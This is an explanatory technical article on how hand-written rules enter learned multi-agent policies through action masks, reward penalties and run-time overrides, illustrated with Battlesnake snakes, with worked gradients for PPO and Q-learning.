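# Hand-written rules in learned multi-agent policies: action masks and reward penalties

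## Where can a hand-written rule enter a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning involves several agents that share one environment, such as the players of a game or the robots in a warehouse. Agents learn their behaviour from experience, but programmers often know something useful before training starts, for instance that a certain move is always fatal. Many programmers build that knowledge into the system as a rule. The rule can act on the choice of action during training, on the reward, or on the trained agent's output.

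### How an agent learns

At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and takes an *action*. The environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. The agent aims for a high *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with a reward that arrives $k$ steps later multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1, so distant rewards count less than near ones.

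A *policy* is a function that gives the probability of an agent taking each action in a given state. In deep reinforcement learning, it is a neural network that produces a raw score, called a *logit*, for each action. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, point out that such a network has a fixed number of outputs. It therefore scores every action in every state, including actions that make no sense there, and the developer has to handle those separately.

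Policy-gradient methods train the network by shifting its weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return. In the most common version, an action $a_t$ taken in state $s_t$ contributes the term

$$\hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

to the update. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\hat{A}_t$ is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the agent's usual result from that state. A positive advantage makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. To know the usual result, the algorithm also learns a *value function*, often a second network, which estimates the return that the current policy will collect from each state.

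Many studies of hand-written rules train their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). A batch of experience is reliable only for evaluating policies close to the one that collected it, and a large update can badly damage the policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If an action had a probability of 0.25 and turned out well, raising it above 0.30 doesn't improve the training objective any further in that round. This lets the algorithm reuse each batch for several updates before collecting more experience.

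### Several agents on one board

The usual single-agent model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the environment's responses follow fixed probabilities. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman objected that this model can only treat other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, while real opponents adapt. A *Markov game* removes this restriction. It has a set of states, and each agent has its own set of actions and its own reward function. The next state depends on the current state and on the *joint action*, the combination of all agents' actions at that step. An agent's reward for a move thus depends on moves it has not yet seen. A policy that beats one opponent may lose to another, and the best policy may have to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any fixed choice.

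*Battlesnake Challenge* (Chung, Luo and colleagues, 2020) turns Battlesnake, a multiplayer version of the arcade game Snake, into a test environment for multi-agent learning with human guidance. Three to five snakes typically share a square board of 7, 11 or 19 cells a side, and on each turn every snake moves up, down, left or right. According to Battlesnake's *Game Rules*, the game engine collects all the moves before carrying them out simultaneously. Five snakes therefore have $4^5$, or 1,024, possible joint actions per turn. A snake starts with 100 points of health and loses one each turn. Food restores its health and makes it one cell longer. A snake dies if its health runs out, if it hits a wall, or if it runs into its own body or another snake's. When two heads meet, the shorter snake dies, or both die if they are the same length. The last surviving snake wins.

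Chung and colleagues train a separate policy for each snake with PPO. Each snake receives the board as a grid with three layers, which mark the food, its own body and its rivals. It gets a reward of −1 for dying, +1 for being the last one alive, and 0.002 for each turn it survives.

Sparse reward is one reason developers use rules. With these numbers, a snake would have to survive 500 turns to earn as much from survival as from one win, and it gets most of its feedback about a bad move only when it dies. An untrained snake also tends to die quickly. If it picks among its four moves with equal probability, then from the second turn on it turns back into its own neck a quarter of the time, so its chance of surviving ten such turns is below 6%, even on an empty board. Much of its early experience therefore consists of very short games that teach it little about food or rivals.

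Those deaths waste only computing time in a simulator, but exploration outside one can be harmful or expensive. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a household robot whose engineers step in during training so that it does not damage itself, break valuables or hurt people. Stappert and colleagues describe a less serious case, in which an untrained stock-control agent reorders goods when the store is already full.

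Some developers also want to guarantee certain behavior, which training alone cannot do. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a correct reward function does not ensure that the finished policy is safe, in part because agents cope badly with states unlike those they trained on. For business settings, Stappert and colleagues argue that managers will trust a learned policy more readily if they can forbid or enforce particular decisions.

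For Battlesnake, Chung and colleagues wrote four rules:

| Rule | Prevents or promotes | Concerns | Matters most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid the walls | prevents | the environment | early in training |
| Do not reverse | prevents | the environment | early in training |
| Go for food when health is low | promotes | the environment | mid-training |
| Kill other snakes | promotes | other agents | late in training |

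None of this is specific to learning. Battlesnake's *Quickstart* lists much the same first goals for people who program their snakes by hand: stay on the board, avoid collisions, and move towards food.

A rule that prevents an action usually needs only one conditional statement, such as forbidding "down" when the snake faces up, whereas a rule that promotes an outcome has to steer the agent through several steps. Food may be six cells away behind a rival, and trapping another snake requires anticipating how it will move. No single action on the current turn amounts to "eat" or "kill", so there is often no obvious action to forbid or require.

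### Three places for the rule against reversing

Take a snake that faces up, so that "down" would kill it, and suppose its developer wants to rule this out.

One option is an *action mask*. At every step of training, code checks the snake's direction and, if the snake is heading up, forbids "down". The system sets the policy's probability for "down" to zero before drawing an action, and the other three moves share all of the probability. The snake never reverses, in training or afterwards, provided the mask stays on. Chung and colleagues kept it on when their masked snakes played live games. They used masks only for the walls and for reversing, since masks suit rules that a single step can satisfy.

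Alternatively, the developer can leave all four moves available and change the reward. A snake that reverses still dies and receives −1, but it also receives an extra *reward penalty*. Chung and colleagues set this penalty at −0.4 for hitting a wall. The snake can still break the rule, and the penalty affects its behaviour only through learning. This method also works for rules that promote an action, because the developer can instead give a bonus, such as for eating when hungry.

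The last option is to train the snake without the rule and apply the rule only in live play. A program checks each move the snake chooses and, if the move is a reversal, substitutes another. This is a *run-time override*; Chung and colleagues use the term "ad-hoc action overwriting". The policy network does not change, so it may keep choosing the forbidden move. Krasowski and colleagues found two common ways to supply the substitute in the literature, a random draw from the safe actions and a fixed fail-safe controller. Their term, action replacement, is broader than "override" because it includes replacement during training. A developer who replaces actions during training must also decide whether the learning algorithm should credit the action that the policy chose or the one that the environment carried out.

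The three devices also need different information. A mask requires checking every action before the agent chooses, whereas a penalty requires checking only the action it took. The difference hardly matters for a snake, since the check takes no time. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) describes a case where it matters in civil engineering, where an action may be a change to a building's design and checking whether the new design meets the constraints can take extensive simulation. Developers currently fall back on penalties when they cannot compute the mask in advance. An override checks the chosen action, and checks others only if the program has to search for a replacement.

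Chung and colleagues took the general scheme from Abel and colleagues, who had developed it for a single agent. Abel and colleagues place a "protocol program" between the agent and the environment. The program can alter the states the agent sees, the actions that reach the environment and the rewards that come back. It treats the agent as a black box, so it works with any learning algorithm. A person may steer the program live, but in their experiments, as in Battlesnake, people provided their input as code written beforehand.

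The version of "action pruning" used by Abel and colleagues in effect combines a block with a penalty, so it differs from a mask on the output layer, although the two often go by the same name. In their example, an agent on a grid tries to step into lava. The program blocks the move and returns the agent's current cell as its next state, with a reward of −200 or lower. The agent gets no signal that the program intervened. The forbidden action therefore remains in the policy, and the agent has to learn to avoid it from the bad reward. Abel and colleagues left the case of several interacting agents to future work, and Chung and colleagues made that extension.

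### Legality, safety and heuristic rules

Where a rule enters is one question. Another is what kind of claim it makes about the action it excludes.

A *legality rule* excludes actions that the environment cannot carry out. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example from the video game Dota 2, where a player cannot buy an item without enough gold. An agent for that game had a full list of 1,837,080 actions, and an action drawn at random from a list that long will usually be impossible.

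A *safety rule* excludes actions that the environment would carry out, with disastrous results. The ban on reversing is one example. In Battlesnake's documented interface, all four directions are valid on every turn, so the engine will execute a reversal and then remove the snake. Chung and colleagues nevertheless write of masking out "invalid actions", a loose usage that is common. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) adopt this usage by defining an action as valid if its preconditions hold and it leads to no catastrophe. They still separate validity from optimality, since many valid actions are poor ones.

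A *heuristic rule* excludes or discourages actions that are possible and survivable but that an expert considers poor. In an example from Stappert and colleagues, a rule limits a factory's production to twice what customers bought in the previous period. The factory could make more, but it would usually be left with unsold stock.

The distinction matters because only a legality rule is certain never to take away a useful action. Deleting an action that the environment cannot execute deletes no outcome. This holds even in games that substitute something for an illegal request. Battlesnake, for example, repeats a snake's previous move if the reply is invalid, but the snake could have asked for that move directly. (A developer should still check for one odd case, an environment where an illegal action works as a pause and no legal action does.)

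A safety rule depends on correctly predicting which moves are fatal. For reversing, the prediction is exact. A rule against entering any cell that a snake's body occupies is less accurate, because the engine removes the last segment of every snake as part of its move, before it eliminates any snake for a collision. The cell under a tail is therefore normally free by the time a head arrives, unless that snake ate on the previous turn and has two segments in its tail cell. When the cell is free, the rule forbids a safe move, which on a crowded board may be the only one left. Krasowski and colleagues describe the same bias in formal safety checks, which never pass an unsafe action but may reject safe ones. Whether leaving the board is fatal depends on the map, so a wall rule that is correct on one map can forbid a harmless move on another.

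Heuristic rules are the riskiest because they exclude actions that are sometimes right. A rule that caps the factory's production at twice the last period's sales is wrong when demand is about to triple. Chung and colleagues warn that their promoting rules could produce snakes that pursue food too much or attack too readily. Eating also has a drawback in this game, because a longer snake has more trouble finding room.

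Abel and colleagues found a condition under which even a heuristic rule never deletes the best action. Suppose the rule's author can estimate the return that follows each action to within $\beta$, and the rule deletes an action only if its estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest one. The best action always survives, because its own estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and any competitor's is at most $\beta$ too high. Bad actions can survive as well, but none that is more than $4\beta$ worse than the best. Abel and colleagues state this as a bound on the whole policy, but their proof covers only a single choice, and the losses from repeated poor choices can add up. To apply the condition, the author needs a value for $\beta$, which someone who writes "eat when hungry" from experience does not have.

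## How does an action mask change what an agent does and learns?

A mask changes an agent's behaviour immediately, because the agent can no longer take the forbidden action. Its effect on learning is less obvious and depends on how the mask is coded.

### The masked softmax

Let $z_a$ be the logit of action $a$ in state $s$, and let the mask $m(s,a)$ be 1 if the rules allow the action and 0 if they forbid it. The masked policy is

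$$\pi^m(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\, e^{z_a}}{\sum_j m(s,j)\, e^{z_j}}$$

A forbidden action adds nothing to the numerator or to the sum, so its probability is zero and the probabilities of the allowed actions still add up to 1.

Take a snake that faces down, so that "up" would run it into its own neck. Suppose the network is untrained and happens to prefer the fatal move:

| Move | Logit | $e^z$ | Probability without mask | Probability with "up" masked |
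| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0 |
| left | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| right | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| down | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The mask preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed moves, so left is about 2.7 times as likely as right in both columns. *No Prior Mask* (2023) expresses this operation as dividing each allowed probability by one minus the forbidden share, here 0.36. Sampling from the original policy until an allowed move comes up would also produce these probabilities.

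An override that swaps a forbidden move for a random allowed one gives different probabilities (left 0.45, right 0.30 and down 0.25) because it splits the forbidden move's 0.64 equally among the other three. Krasowski and colleagues note that this random replacement pushes the agent towards exploring and away from using what it has learned.

Most code applies the mask by changing the logits before the softmax. Huang and Ontañón replace a forbidden logit with a large negative number such as $-10^8$, while Stappert and colleagues set it to minus infinity. Computers round $e^{-10^8}$ to zero, so the two methods usually give the same result, but they differ when a rule forbids every action.

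### What reaches the network

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, making one action more likely makes the others less likely. If the agent takes action $a$, the gradient of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ with respect to the logits is $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$ for $a$ and $-\pi(i \mid s)$ for every other action $i$.

Huang and Ontañón work through a game with four actions that ends after one move and always pays +1. All four logits are 1.0, so each action has probability 0.25. If the agent takes the first action, the gradient is

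$$[0.75,\ -0.25,\ -0.25,\ -0.25]$$

Now suppose the third action is invalid. With the mask on, the other three have probability 0.33 each, and taking the first action gives

$$[0.67,\ -0.33,\ 0,\ -0.33]$$

The masked action's logit receives no gradient, however the episode turns out. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) derives the same result and notes that, oddly, training penalizes an allowed action that turned out badly more than a forbidden one. In the snake example, nothing directly pushes the logit for "up" below 2 in that state. It can still drift, because updates for other moves change the earlier layers that all the logits share, but this drift doesn't reflect whether "up" is a good move. Zabounidis and colleagues add that the shared layers get no signal to help distinguish states where an action is valid from states where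 it isn't. This matters little while the mask stays on.

When a mask leaves only one action, the policy learns nothing in that state. The remaining action has probability 1, so its gradient is $1 - 1 = 0$. The value function can still learn from the reward that follows.

### Why the masked gradient is a true policy gradient

Huang and Ontañón prove that a policy-gradient method can still improve a policy when a mask changes its action probabilities. The policy gradient theorem, which justifies the updates of all policy-gradient methods, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's weights. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations and the softmax are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of the weights and the theorem applies to it.

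The proof applies only if the mask depends on the state alone. It wouldn't cover a rule that forbade every action whose probability fell below 0.1, because that mask would change as the weights changed.

Reboul and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by treating the mask as part of the environment. In their model, a forbidden action sends the agent to a dead-end state with no further reward. They observe that if the agent knows the mask in advance, learning the rest is statistically the same as an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Both results concern the restricted problem. The masked gradient improves the masked policy, but the best masked policy may be worse than the best unmasked one if the rule removes a useful action.

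### Sampling with the mask but learning without it

A common mistake is to apply the mask when the agent picks an action but not when computing the gradient. Huang and Ontañón call this naive invalid action masking. In their four-action game, the naive gradient is the first of the two vectors above, so the update lowers the logit of an action the agent could not have tried, even though every action gives the same reward.

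One can compute the size of the error. Write $\mu$ for the masked policy that picks the actions, $\pi$ for the unmasked one, and $A(a)$ for the advantage estimate of action $a$. Averaged over the actions the agent might take in a state, the naive update to the logits differs from the correct one by

$$c\,(\mu - \pi), \qquad c = \sum_a \mu(a) A(a)$$

The number $c$ is the average advantage of the agent's own actions. An agent can't on average do better than its usual result, so if the value function were exact, $c$ would be zero and naive masking would do no harm on average. In practice the value function is not exact, especially early in training.

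For the snake, $\mu - \pi$ is −0.64 for up, +0.43 for left, +0.16 for right and +0.06 for down. The snake never moves up, but errors in the value function still make the naive update change "up", regardless of what happened on the board. The update lowers "up" when the value function is too pessimistic ($c$ is positive) and raises it when the value function is too optimistic ($c$ is negative).

The same error occurs in training language models, where the sampler often keeps only the most probable tokens (the word pieces the model writes) while the learner computes gradients over the whole vocabulary. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, show that a constant shift in the advantages then moves the logits in proportion to $\mu - \pi$. In a simplified model with two groups of tokens, they find that a positive shift moves the policy towards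 the sampler ever more slowly, whereas a negative shift moves probability to the excluded tokens at a rate that increases until they hold about two thirds of the total.

Reweighting each sample by $\pi(a)/\mu(a)$, the usual correction for data from a different policy, does not fix the error here. The ratio is the same for every allowed action, 0.36 in the snake example, so it shrinks the error without changing its direction. On a 2-billion-parameter language model, Wang and colleagues found that this reweighting left 98% of the drift in place. Computing the gradient over only the tokens the sampler had kept removes the drift entirely. On a 9-billion-parameter model, this method raised accuracy on unseen maths problems by 8.8 percentage points over the uncorrected method after ten training steps.

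These figures come from language models with masks based on probability, so they don't carry over to hand-written rules. The formula still applies because it holds for any set of excluded actions. In Huang and Ontañón's game experiments, agents trained with naive masking still learned the task, but with far larger jumps between successive policies than under any other method they tried.

### Masks in PPO

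PPO compares an action's new probability with its old one, so both must use the same mask. Suppose the snake moved left with masked probability 0.67, and the training code recomputes that probability without the mask and gets 0.24. The ratio is 0.36 before any learning, well outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2.

If the move turned out well, PPO's clipping lets its unmasked probability rise until the ratio reaches 1.2, which here means from 0.24 to 0.80 in one round. If the move turned out badly, the ratio is already below 0.8, so the clipped term applies, the gradient is zero, and the agent would learn nothing from the failure.

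The safe practice is to store the mask with the state, action and reward, and reuse it in every update on that batch. Recomputing it later is risky because a rule may depend on facts about the environment that the agent's observation leaves out. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large language model, calls the same procedure "Keep Sampling Mask". Its training system records which tokens the sampler excluded and excludes them again when it computes the new policy's probabilities.

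The SB3 Contrib library's *Maskable PPO* gets the mask from the environment and applies it automatically during training. Outside training, the developer has to pass the mask in with each prediction. The code raises no error if the mask is missing, so a developer can train an agent with a mask and accidentally deploy it without one.

Many PPO implementations also give the policy a small bonus for its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, to keep it exploring. This entropy has to be computed from the masked probabilities too. Suppose a snake's network gives "up" and "left" equal, high logits and the other two moves very low ones. Without the mask, the policy's entropy is 0.69. With "up" masked, the snake almost always goes left and the entropy is close to zero. A bonus computed from the unmasked probabilities would reward the snake for exploration that the mask prevents.

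Entropy sums the terms $-p \log p$. If a masked action has a logit of minus infinity, its term becomes zero times infinity, which a computer can't evaluate. The code must either set that term to zero explicitly or replace minus infinity with a large negative finite number.

### Masks in value-based methods

Some algorithms have no policy network. Q-learning, the best known, estimates a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action, the return from taking $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores at random. After each step, which pays $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

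$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Krasowski and colleagues explain that in the deep-learning version, the mask belongs in three places: the random exploration, the choice of the best action, and the maximum inside the target. The last is the easiest to forget. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses a small decision tree to show the problem with leaving the mask out there. One branch leads to a fork between an unsafe path with a reward of 3 and a safe path with a reward of 1. The other branch is safe and has a reward of 2.

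- Q-learning without any mask takes the unsafe path and gets 3.
- If the mask applies only when the agent acts, the agent still values the first branch at 3 and enters it. At the fork the mask blocks the unsafe path, and the agent gets 1.
- If the mask also applies in the target, the first branch is worth 1, so the agent takes the other one and gets 2.

The second agent never breaks the rule, but it performs worse than it could under the rule because it plans as if the rule did not exist. An agent trained without the rule and overridden at run time has the same weakness. If an agent trains under the mask but the target leaves the mask out, its value estimates for forbidden actions are also unreliable, because it has never tried them. The maximum in the target then tends to pick the most overestimated action.

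### Actions with several parts

In many games an action has several components. Huang and Ontañón use μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, where a player chooses a unit, a type of action (such as move, harvest or attack) and the details, such as a direction or a target. On a map of 24 by 24 cells there are about 3.1 billion combinations. Their network therefore scores the options for each component separately instead of scoring whole combinations. It produces 1,188 logits, with a separate group for each component, and draws each component independently. The probability of the whole action is the product of the components' probabilities.

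Separate masks on the parts of an action can't express every rule. Suppose the player owns a worker, which can move but not train soldiers, and a barracks, which can train soldiers but not move. A mask on units allows both units, and a mask on action types allows both "move" and "produce", so the agent can still order the barracks to move. Forbidding "move" would also stop the worker from moving. Huang and Ontañón masked only the choice of unit and the choice of attack target, for simplicity, and accepted that the agent could still pick details that didn't fit the action type.

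A complete solution samples the parts of an action in order. The agent chooses a unit, the code builds a mask of action types for that unit, the agent chooses a type, and so on. Each later probability is then conditional on the earlier choices, and the training code must store the mask used at each step.

### Combining rules

Most systems have more than one rule. Stappert and colleagues define two ways to combine masks. *Conjunction* allows an action only if both masks allow it. In *priority order*, the second mask applies only in states where the first forbids no actions.

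In a car factory's paint shop, cars arrive in a random order of colours, and an agent can store each one in a buffer lane or send a stored car to be painted. It aims to change colour as rarely as possible. One rule, greedy retrieval, requires the agent to send out a stored car whenever its colour matches the current paint. Another, fast-track, requires it to put an arriving car of the current colour into an empty lane, ready to leave on the next step. Stappert and colleagues describe both rules as provably optimal, but together they can forbid every action. Suppose the current colour is red, a red car is waiting at a lane's exit, another red car is arriving and a lane is empty. Greedy retrieval then allows only retrieval, and fast-track allows only storage. The rules conflict because each allows one good action and bans all others, including those that are just as good.

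Stappert and colleagues rank greedy retrieval first and fast-track second. A third rule, which stores cars behind others of the same colour, comes last because they can't prove it optimal. They then combine the resulting mask with one that blocks impossible actions, such as retrieving from an empty lane, so the agent can take only actions that both masks allow.

A rule that must always hold, such as a ban on reversing, should be combined with the other rules by conjunction rather than ranked among them. The ban forbids one move on every turn, so if it came first in a priority order, no later rule would ever apply. If it came second, the snake could reverse whenever the first rule was active.

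Simple safety rules can also conflict. Suppose a snake is moving up along the left wall, and a longer rival's head is one cell above and one cell to the right of its own. The snake's developer has written one rule against entering a wall or a body, and another against entering a cell that a longer rival's head could reach this turn.

| Move | Walls and bodies | Longer rival | Both rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
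| up | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| right | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| left | forbidden (wall) | allowed | forbidden |
| down | forbidden (own neck) | allowed | forbidden |

Each rule alone allows two moves, but together they forbid all four. If the code uses minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero, and the invalid result can spread through the network at the next update. If the code replaces every forbidden logit with $-10^8$, all four logits are equal and the snake picks a move at random without raising an error. Half the time it moves into the wall or its own neck and dies, whereas moving up or right would be fatal only if the rival entered the same cell.

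A formal safety check can rule out such dead ends. Krasowski and colleagues allow an action only if every state it could lead to also has a safe action, so an agent that starts in a safe state always has a safe action available. Rules that look only one move ahead don't guarantee this, so they need a fallback. A reasonable one is to allow only the actions that satisfy every rule and, if there are none, to drop the least important rule and try again. In the example, this drops the rule about the rival and lets the policy choose between up and right.

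### Masks that leave room

If a mask always forced the expert's choice, the agent would just be the expert's rule. Stappert and colleagues suggest allowing everything close to it. If $h(s)$ is the action the heuristic recommends, the mask is

$$m(s,a) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ |h(s) - a| \le M, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A larger $M$ gives the agent more freedom. In the stock-control problem, the agent orders goods in multiples of 10, up to 100. The heuristic is to order enough to bring the stock, including goods on the way, up to a target, which is 18 in one setting. With 4 items in stock and none on the way, the recommended order is 14. With $M = 10$, the agent may order 10 or 20. A one-sided version allows any order at least as large as the recommendation, so the agent could order 20 to 100 here.

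This mask can also rule out every action. If stock plus incoming goods is 40, the heuristic recommends −22, and no possible order is within 10 of that. This can't happen during normal operation, because the mask keeps the total at or below 28, and at 28 an order of zero is still allowed. But a warehouse that starts with 40 items would have no allowed action on the first day.

The method also works only for actions with a natural ordering, such as order sizes. The paint shop's lanes and colours have no such ordering, so Stappert and colleagues could only enforce the storage heuristic fully or leave it out.

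A *soft mask* makes an action less likely without removing it. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) writes a mask as $\log m$ added to each logit. When $m = 1$, the logit doesn't change. As $m$ approaches 0, so does the action's probability. Values in between give a soft mask. For example, setting $m = 0.1$ for the snake's "up" action subtracts 2.3 from its logit and cuts its probability from 0.64 to 0.15.

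Developers can derive $m$ from an estimate of risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) does this with a shield, a component that checks actions against a formal safety specification. The specification is a small logic program with probabilities, for example that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) gives the resulting policy compactly:

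$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\, \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Suppose a car's policy accelerates or brakes with equal probability, and braking is always safe. If there is certain to be an obstacle ahead, accelerating is safe with probability 0.1, and the probability of choosing it falls from 0.50 to 0.09. If the car's vision network estimates only a 50% chance of an obstacle, accelerating is safe with probability 0.55, and the probability of choosing it falls to 0.35. The calculation is differentiable, so training can pass gradients through it to both the policy and the vision network.

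The formula uses only the relative safety of actions. If every action is equally dangerous, the shield leaves the policy unchanged. This avoids an empty mask but gives no warning of the danger.

The term "soft mask" has a second meaning. In *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games*, Kristensen and Burelli (2020) use it to mean giving the network the valid moves as an extra input layer. This does not change the logits, and the network has to learn what the layer means.

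An agent with a soft mask on its logits still takes the masked action now and then, so the action's logit receives a gradient. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this as an advantage because agents can learn from the unsafe actions they occasionally take. If the rule was wrong and the action increases reward, training can raise the logit by 2.3 and cancel the mask completely. A soft mask therefore can't guarantee that the agent will never take the action.

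## How does a penalty change learning, and why do masks usually train faster?

A penalty leaves every action available and changes only what the agent earns for it. Let $b(s,a)$ be 1 if a rule forbids action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. The agent then trains on the reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, b(s,a)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. For Chung and colleagues' wall rule, $\lambda$ is 0.4. The size of $\lambda$ determines whether the best policy obeys the rule. It doesn't determine whether the agent ever finds that policy.

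### The break-even rule

Let $J(\pi)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ expects under the original reward, and $N(\pi)$ the number of times it expects to break the rule, discounted like the reward. Its penalized return is $J(\pi) - \lambda N(\pi)$. If $J_0$ is the highest return available without ever breaking the rule, a rule-breaking policy does worse than the best obedient one when

$$\lambda > \frac{J(\pi) - J_0}{N(\pi)}$$

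In words, a penalty deters a violation only if it exceeds what the violation gains.

Suppose a developer penalizes snakes for moving next to a longer rival's head, and in one position such a move raises a snake's chance of winning from 30% to 40%. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for death, so the move gains 0.2, ignoring discounting and the small survival reward. It is still the snake's best move with a penalty of 0.1, but a penalty of 0.3 deters it, even though the rule is wrong in this position. Driving into a wall gains nothing, so penalizing it doesn't change the best policy, whatever the size of the penalty, and can only affect how the snake learns.

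An agent may break a safety rule because obeying takes longer. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) give an example with four states in *ROSARL*. The agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from its goal, and every step carries a penalty of 1. If entering the unsafe state carries the same penalty, the best policy goes straight there, because it loses 1 instead of 2. The penalty for entering the unsafe state has to exceed 2 before the agent prefers the goal.

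For tasks without discounting, they derive a general threshold for the reward on entering an unsafe state:

$$(R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. $D$ is the longest time the agent can expect to take before the task ends, and $C$, between 0 and 1, measures how much its choices affect its chance of ending safely. In the example, $D$ is 2, $C$ is 1 and rewards run from −1 to 0, which gives a threshold of −2. Any reward below the threshold makes the best policy as safe as the environment permits, whatever the task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state the converse, that any milder penalty makes the best policy unsafe. This claim is too strong, since an unsafe action that gains nothing needs no penalty.

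Delay raises the required penalty too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that, once it enters an unsafe state, stays there and loses $C$ on every step (a different $C$ from the one above). If an unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps, comparing the best case for the unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

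With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a disaster 10 steps away requires a $C$ of about 1.9, and one 30 steps away requires about 22.6. Discounting doesn't shrink an immediate penalty, which is a reason to penalize the move that makes a disaster inevitable rather than the disaster itself.

A developer who doesn't know the break-even point might choose a huge penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties between 0 and 5 on a small grid with a lava cell, where a quarter of the agent's moves went in a random direction. The agent fell into the lava more often with small penalties and took longer to settle on a policy with large ones. They suggest having the agent set the penalty during training to the gap between the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far.

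### Why a harmless penalty can stop exploration

If no optimal policy ever takes a penalized action, the penalty can't change which policies are optimal, because their returns stay the same and no other policy's return rises. The penalty can still affect learning, because a policy-gradient algorithm compares each action's result with the agent's usual result at that point in training.

Suppose the agent takes forbidden action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$. The penalty lowers the value of $a$ by $\lambda$ and the agent's average result in that state by $\lambda\pi(a)$. The advantage of $a$ therefore falls by $\lambda(1-\pi(a))$, and the advantage of every other action rises by $\lambda\pi(a)$. Since the agent tries $a$ only a fraction $\pi(a)$ of the time, the penalty's average push on its logit is

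$$-\lambda\,\pi(a)\,(1-\pi(a))$$

For the snake that moves "up" into its neck with probability 0.64, a penalty of 0.4 gives a push of −0.09. Once the probability drops to 0.01, the push is only −0.004. The agent has to make the mistake repeatedly to learn from it, and the probability never quite reaches zero.

The penalty also favours every allowed action equally, including doing nothing. This matters when an agent can only learn by making mistakes. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) gives a severe example with a single agent, which must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path resets the agent's position, so it must probe for the path and remember what it finds. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, and the reward for success is +1.

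Six types of network were trained on this task, with ten runs of 20 million steps each. The five with memory succeeded in 14–20% of test episodes, and the one without memory in 6%. With a penalty of 1/128 for every step off the path, the success rate fell to 0% for all six.

Malegaonkar and colleagues treat the penalty as leaving the optimum unchanged, because an agent that knew the path would never fall. An agent that has to find the path will fall sometimes, but the penalty for a fall is less than 1% of the reward for a success, so a competent agent should still search. For an untrained agent that, say, falls 20 times per episode and succeeds once in 100 episodes, searching gives an average reward of 0.01 − 0.16 = −0.15 per episode, while staying on cells it knows to be safe gives 0. The trained agents stayed on safe cells, where their moves remained quite random. Over the last 80% of training,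 the median episode had no falls and lasted the full 128 steps.

With a bonus for visiting new places, the two best networks reached success rates of 0.55–0.59 despite the penalty, about the same as with the bonus and no penalty. The smaller of the two bonuses tested was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty for a fall, yet it worked as well as the larger one for the stronger network. So the bonus apparently doesn't have to outweigh the penalty, as long as it gives the agent some reason to leave the safe cells. The penalty caused no collapse in a second task, where each move reduced the agent's reward and there was no equivalent place to stay without losing reward.

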